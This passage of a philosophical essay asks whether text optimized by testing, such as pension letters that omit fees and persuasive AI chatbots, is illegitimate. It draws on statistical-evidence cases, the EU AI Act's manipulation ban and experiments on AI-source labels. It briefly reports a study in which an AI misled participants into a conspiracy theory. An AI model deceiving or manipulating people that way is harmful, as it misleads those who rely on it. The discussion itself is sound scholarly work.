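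It isn't clear that people applied the right discount. The notice reduced the estimated effect on all 60 policies. If the chatbot had a good case for some of them, people presumably discounted that too.

Giving people the missing facts can do more than telling them where a message came from. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points and ended up lower than before the experiment. Because participants received both a warning about the source and corrections, the corrections may not account for the whole drop. Correcting the claims also required somebody to know what the first conversation had got wrong, whereas a saver who receives a letter that doesn't mention fees has nobody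 to tell him about them.

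## Whether a statistical difference can count against a single message

Suppose a researcher reads a large sample of pension letters and finds that 60% of those that won a sign-up test mislead savers about something important, compared with 10% of those that sincere advisers wrote. Nobody has made this comparison, and the real figures could be much closer. Now suppose a saver has a letter that won a sign-up test, and an adviser somewhere has written the same words. What can the saver conclude about the letter?

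A defender of the objection might say that the statistical difference doesn't count against a single message at all. The same text belongs to both groups, so there is no more reason to judge it by the winners' 60% than by the advisers' 10%. If the text misleads savers, a critic can show this by comparing it with the facts about the fund. Condemning it for the faults of other letters when it doesn't mislead anyone is like finding someone guilty of theft because most of their neighbours are thieves.

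The point about the two groups isn't very strong because, although the text belongs to both, the saver's copy reached him by only one route. Narrowing the group to test-winning letters that use exactly these words still helps. The 60% figure then adds nothing on matters the saver can judge by reading. But companies could send the same words about many funds, some cheap and some expensive, and he can't tell from the words which kind his is.

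The comparison with finding someone guilty needs a longer answer, because people object to such verdicts even when the statistics are very good.

### The rodeo and the taxi

*The Probable and the Provable*, by the philosopher L. J. Cohen (1977), describes a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is therefore 0.501. Civil courts are supposed to find for the side that is more probably right, so it seems that the organizers should win the price of admission from A. By the same reasoning, they could win it from everyone in the seats, including the 499 who paid. Cohen later wrote that our intuitions of justice revolt against such a judgment.

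A wider margin doesn't remove the problem. In a case from Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, two men who hate Summers shoot at him independently. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95, but Thomson expects us to feel uncomfortable about convicting him of murder on that evidence. (Both men are plainly guilty of attempted murder.)

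In Thomson's main case, a taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. She couldn't see its colour, but Red Cab operated 60% of the taxis in town that night. Thomson suggests that people feel the lack of *individualized evidence* here, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them caused the accident. The number of red taxis in town has no such connection with the accident.

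Individualized evidence needn't make a conclusion more probable, since an eyewitness can be less reliable than a good statistic. Thomson argues that if a jury convicts Tice because of the 95 pellets and is right, it is right only by luck. She sympathizes with people who think it unjust to impose a penalty on that basis. Many people seem to share this reluctance to penalize someone on statistical evidence. According to the philosopher Lewis Ross, psychologists have confirmed it in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

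A saver who wants compensation from the pension company could run into the same difficulty. Suppose, as before, that 2% of savers sign up when a letter mentions the fees and 3% when it doesn't. Suppose also that anyone who would sign up after reading about the fees would sign up without reading about them. Among savers who signed up after the letter that omitted them, the share who did so because of the omission is

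$$\frac{s_{\text{without}} - s_{\text{with}}}{s_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.03 - 0.02}{0.03} = \frac{1}{3},$$

where $s_{\text{with}}$ and $s_{\text{without}}$ are the sign-up rates with and without the fees. If 5% had signed up without the fees, the share would be 60%, which is exactly Mrs Smith's probability against Red Cab. The company's own test would then show that the omission had changed most of these savers' decisions, but not whose. A saver who had emailed his sister that he was switching because there seemed to be no extra charges would have individualized evidence.

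Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence because they point to a cause. If the racial composition of an organization's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, this suggests that the organization intends to discriminate, and such an intention would also explain why it turned down a particular applicant.

Some statistics about optimized letters suggest why a particular letter reads as it does. If variants that mention fees keep losing sign-up tests, a winning letter may omit the fees because testing eliminated the variants that mentioned them. But if none of the thousand variants tested for this letter mentioned fees, that explanation is false here, even if it is true of many other letters. A critic who wants to use a statistic about a population against one of its members should therefore find what causes the difference and check whether that cause operated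 in this case.

### Caution and blame

A saver deciding what to do with his pension doesn't have to find anyone guilty, as a court does. An example in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (Buchak 2014) shows why this matters. Someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room. You know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. If you had to bet, you should bet on Jake, since the probability that he did it is about 91%. But you shouldn't blame him, because you have no evidence about him in particular.

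Now suppose that men and women steal equally often, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take the phone. The probability that he took it is slightly lower than before, but Buchak thinks you can reasonably believe he did. She concludes that *credence*, the degree of confidence that should guide a bet, and outright belief depend on different features of the evidence, and that blame requires belief. Even if 99.9% of people like you steal, she says, nobody may blame you for stealing because of that statistic alone.

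Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, find the same contrast in other cases. If almost everyone at your workplace speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs, it would still be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague for it without other evidence. But a doctor who ignored statistics when making a diagnosis would be negligent, and a buyer torn between two cars may choose the one from a region that tends to produce fuel-efficient cars. They doubt that any single theory explains all these cases, so it would be rash to rely heavily on Thomson's.

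A saver who leaves his pension where it is because of a letter's origin is acting like the car buyer, and he hasn't accused the company of anything. The contrast applies to favourable judgments too. Enoch and Spectre think it equally ridiculous to praise two philosophers for their courage just because philosophers tend to be courageous. The saver may rely more on an adviser's letter because advisers are usually honest, but that is no reason to admire this adviser's honesty.

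Caution can still hurt people. Buchak describes a shopkeeper who wonders whether to keep a close eye on a teenager. The statistics may make watching her worthwhile, but it feels like calling her a thief. Similarly, a company that tests its letters and also checks them carefully will lose business if savers distrust every tested letter. But no company is entitled to a saver's pension, and this one can reassure savers by printing its fees. The teenager can do much less to show she isn't a thief.

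### Checking, doubting and condemning

The saver could respond to the letter's origin by checking the letter more carefully, by believing it less, or by calling it illegitimate. The statistics don't support these responses equally.

Checking a message needs less evidence to justify it than any other response. In the earlier calculation, a letter that doesn't mention fees meant about an 8% chance of a high fee if an adviser sent it and 30% if the system did. Suppose a high fee would cost the saver £10,000 in the long run, and he would stay with his old fund if he knew about it. Finding out is then worth about £800 to him on average if an adviser sent the letter and £3,000 if the system did. Spending an hour reading the fee schedule is worthwhile in either case, but paying an expert £1,500 to look into the fees is worthwhile only if the letter came from the system.

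Suppose he can check everything that matters to him, and he finds that the letter is accurate and omits nothing important. If he trusts his checks, the letter's origin gives him no further evidence about whether it is misleading, so he has no reason to keep discounting it because 60% of letters like it are misleading.

Often he can't check what the letter says, such as whether the fund's managers invest cautiously. He should then believe the letter less than he would if it came from an adviser, because the difference between the populations is the best evidence he has, but that doesn't mean he should believe the managers are reckless.

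Believing a message less because it was optimized is a response that is easy to abuse. A saver who hates changing anything could dismiss the new fund's letter as optimized and forget that his old fund probably tests its letters too. Yudkowsky, who warned against using his story in this way, pointed out that calling your opponent a clever arguer is itself a clever argument if your aim is to keep the beliefs you started with. Two safeguards are to apply the same discount to optimized letters you agree with and to keep the discount in proportion to the evidence. Choosing among candidate replies lowered the accuracy of Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama models by only about two percentage points, which is too little to justify ignoring what a chatbot says.

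Whether the statistics can justify calling the letter illegitimate depends on what "illegitimate" means. If it means that the company wronged the saver by misleading him, the statistics can't justify the label. If he could check the letter, he should judge it by what he found. Otherwise, accusing the sender of every such letter would make him wrong 40% of the time.

But "illegitimate" can also mean something closer to "unsafe". If a food inspector learns that 60% of the tins in a batch are contaminated, she is right to withdraw the whole batch, even though many of the tins are fine. Someone makes the same kind of judgment when they say that nobody should send or rely on test-winning letters until a person has checked them. Statistics are the right evidence for that kind of judgment.

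### Judging the practice of optimizing

The rodeo's organizers may not be able to sue A, but they can use the same figures to justify building a higher fence and selling tickets next year. Similarly, a regulator could require companies that choose letters by how many sign-ups they produce to have somebody look for missing drawbacks, or to print the fees in a standard place. Such a rule would also slightly burden companies whose letters were already fine. Someone who thinks a message's legitimacy depends only on its content could support the rule, because its purpose is to improve the content of future letters.

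It is harder to say whether a bad practice counts against each letter it produces. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone was still wrong to drive. Accident statistics explain why, but the police use a breath test to prove that a particular driver was drunk. Similarly, statistics about misleading letters could show that sending a winning letter without checking it is dangerous, but investigators could use the company's records to establish whether it checked a particular letter. So a statistical difference can count against sending a single letter by making it a serious risk, even if the letter turns out to be harmless.

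Thomson describes a case in which someone has a complaint of this sort even though nothing goes wrong. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and a winner who can't produce the ticket has to wait six months for the prize. Going only by the odds, Alfred tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose that lottery," and urges him to throw his tickets away. If Bert does so and then loses, he is no worse off for following the advice. Thomson thinks he still has as much right to complain as if he had won, because Alfred invited him to rely on inside information that Alfred didn't have.

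A company that writes "This fund is right for you" in a letter also invites people to rely on that claim. If the company chose the sentence only because it brought in sign-ups, the saver could have Bert's complaint even if the fund *is* right for him. He would have less reason to complain about the adviser, who looked into the fund before recommending it, though she should have checked the fees more carefully. Thomson adds that the assurance we need before saying "I know" increases with what the listener could lose by relying on us. We need much more assurance to advise someone about a pension than to tell a friend that there is cold chicken in the fridge.

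This complaint is about the act of sending the message, so a defender of the objection can accept it and still hold that the two texts are equally good. It also doesn't apply to every optimized message. A hospital that reminds a patient about Tuesday's appointment knows the appointment is on Tuesday, however it chose the wording.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

European law already has a rule about manipulation that applies to AI systems and not to individual messages. When the European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026, it added bans on certain sexual images to Article 5 but left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the Act with the changes marked, sets out the current text. It prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if the following conditions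 hold:

- **Technique.** The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- **Objective or effect.** The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- **Decision.** This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
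- **Harm.** The way this happens causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, describes the conditions as cumulative, so the ban applies only to a system that meets all of them. Winning a sign-up test isn't one of the conditions. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The hospital's reminder system clearly falls outside the ban because it doesn't harm anyone. The pension system might fall within it, since losing a quarter of one's savings is plausibly a significant harm.

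Because "objective" and "effect" are alternatives, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. The word "purposefully" complicates this reading. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduced official guidance on the ban. The law firm Freshfields summarizes that guidance as covering techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or objectively aim to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

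An omission that survived because it raised sign-ups seems more than incidental, even if nobody planned it. But the company might find it harder to dispute the word "deceptive". According to Freshfields, deceptive techniques include presenting misleading information with the effect of deceiving people, and a letter that gives savers a false impression of the fund's costs could do that.

The ban covers effects on a group and harm that is reasonably likely, so statistics are natural evidence of a breach. In a case under this rule, the company's test results could help to show that leaving out the fees changed some savers' decisions, without anyone having to identify those savers. But a saver who sued for compensation would have to show that the omission changed his own decision.

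The rule can treat the two pension letters differently. An adviser who writes her own letter isn't using an AI system, so the ban doesn't apply to her, however misleading the letter is. That doesn't make her letter better than the system's, and other laws may well forbid her to mislead her clients.

### The same text with different labels

Most of these arguments assume that savers know where a letter came from. In several experiments, researchers have given people the same text with different stated origins to see how they react.

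Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

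Other studies found that labelling something as AI-made does lower people's opinion of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful, novel and meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. In another, people rated news articles more favourably when told that a human had written them, although readers who didn't know the source had rated computer-written articles as more credible. Across 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among participants who already suspected it.

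These results may conflict less than they seem. Schilke and Reimann, who ran the 13 experiments, measured trust in the people and organizations that disclosed using AI, while Gallegos and colleagues measured views about a policy. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae that measured both kinds of reaction. Readers' trust in the quality of a text stayed the same when they learned that its author had used AI, but they thought the author was less qualified and less hard-working. People can apparently think less of a sender without changing their minds about the message, much as defenders of the objection recommend.

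An AI label can also make people more receptive. In *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (2025), Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek attributed arguments against people's opinions to either an AI or a human. People were more open to the arguments when they thought an AI had made them, apparently because they expected an AI to be less biased and less intent on persuading them. If a company had trained the AI to persuade, that expectation would be wrong, and an accurate label would have made readers less careful.

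None of these labels stated the fact that matters in the pension case, which is whether somebody chose the text for its effect. Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it doesn't settle that. A human copywriter can test a thousand slogans, and an AI can summarize a fund's fees without trying to sell the fund. The fuller notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, which halved their chatbot's persuasive effect, comes closer because it revealed what the chatbot was trying to do.

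We also can't learn from the experiments how much people *should* discount an optimized message. Participants who valued an identical painting less may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have cared about what an artist meant by it. To judge whether a discount is right, we need to compare it with how often messages of that origin mislead people.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that people distrust AI-written content mainly where they believe only some of the content is AI-written. Labels are also most informative there. A company that discloses its use of AI or a sign-up test may therefore lose trust to a competitor that does the same without disclosing it. If disclosure is voluntary, the most careful companies might lose the most by it, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

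### Influence that depends on hiding its origin

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence, which its targets don't notice and couldn't easily become aware of. A critic might therefore propose a test that counts a message's influence as hidden if the message would stop working once readers knew where it came from. The company's letter could well fail this test, because a saver who learned how the company chose it would no longer find its silence about fees reassuring.

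The proposed test wrongly condemns some legitimate influences, since an influence may fail on disclosure only because the reader is prejudiced. Many academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers, partly because some reviewers would unfairly reject good work by unknown people. Such a reviewer would not be persuaded by the paper if its origin were known, but hiding the name helps the reviewer judge it on its merits. Similarly, a voter might reject a sound argument on hearing that the other party had made it.

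The test also misses some cases, because a frightening picture or a flattering tone can keep influencing you after somebody has told you why it is there. So although AI labels didn't weaken persuasion in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, something about the influence may still have been hidden.

It is better to ask why disclosure would weaken the message. The letter worked partly because the saver assumed that someone would have warned him about a high fee, and learning about the sign-up test corrects that assumption. This fits Susser and colleagues' idea fairly well, especially if the company knew that savers would make the assumption and kept quiet about the test for that reason. The saver also couldn't easily discover that the versions with the fees had lost. But if he rejects the letter only because he dislikes computers, disclosure hasn't uncovered anything that was misleading him.

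An experiment could help separate these reactions. Researchers could send savers the same letter, tell half of them about the sign-up test, and give half of each group a clear statement of the fees. If learning about the test put off only people who hadn't seen the statement, it would probably be correcting a mistaken assumption about the fees. If it put off people who had seen the statement just as much, they would be reacting to something else, possibly prejudice or a reasonable worry about other omissions.

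A company could also include the disclosure in its test. If it stated in every variant that it would send whichever version brought in the most sign-ups, a letter could win only by persuading people who had the chance to read that. The winner might still omit the fees, because savers can't learn from the disclosure what the letter leaves out.
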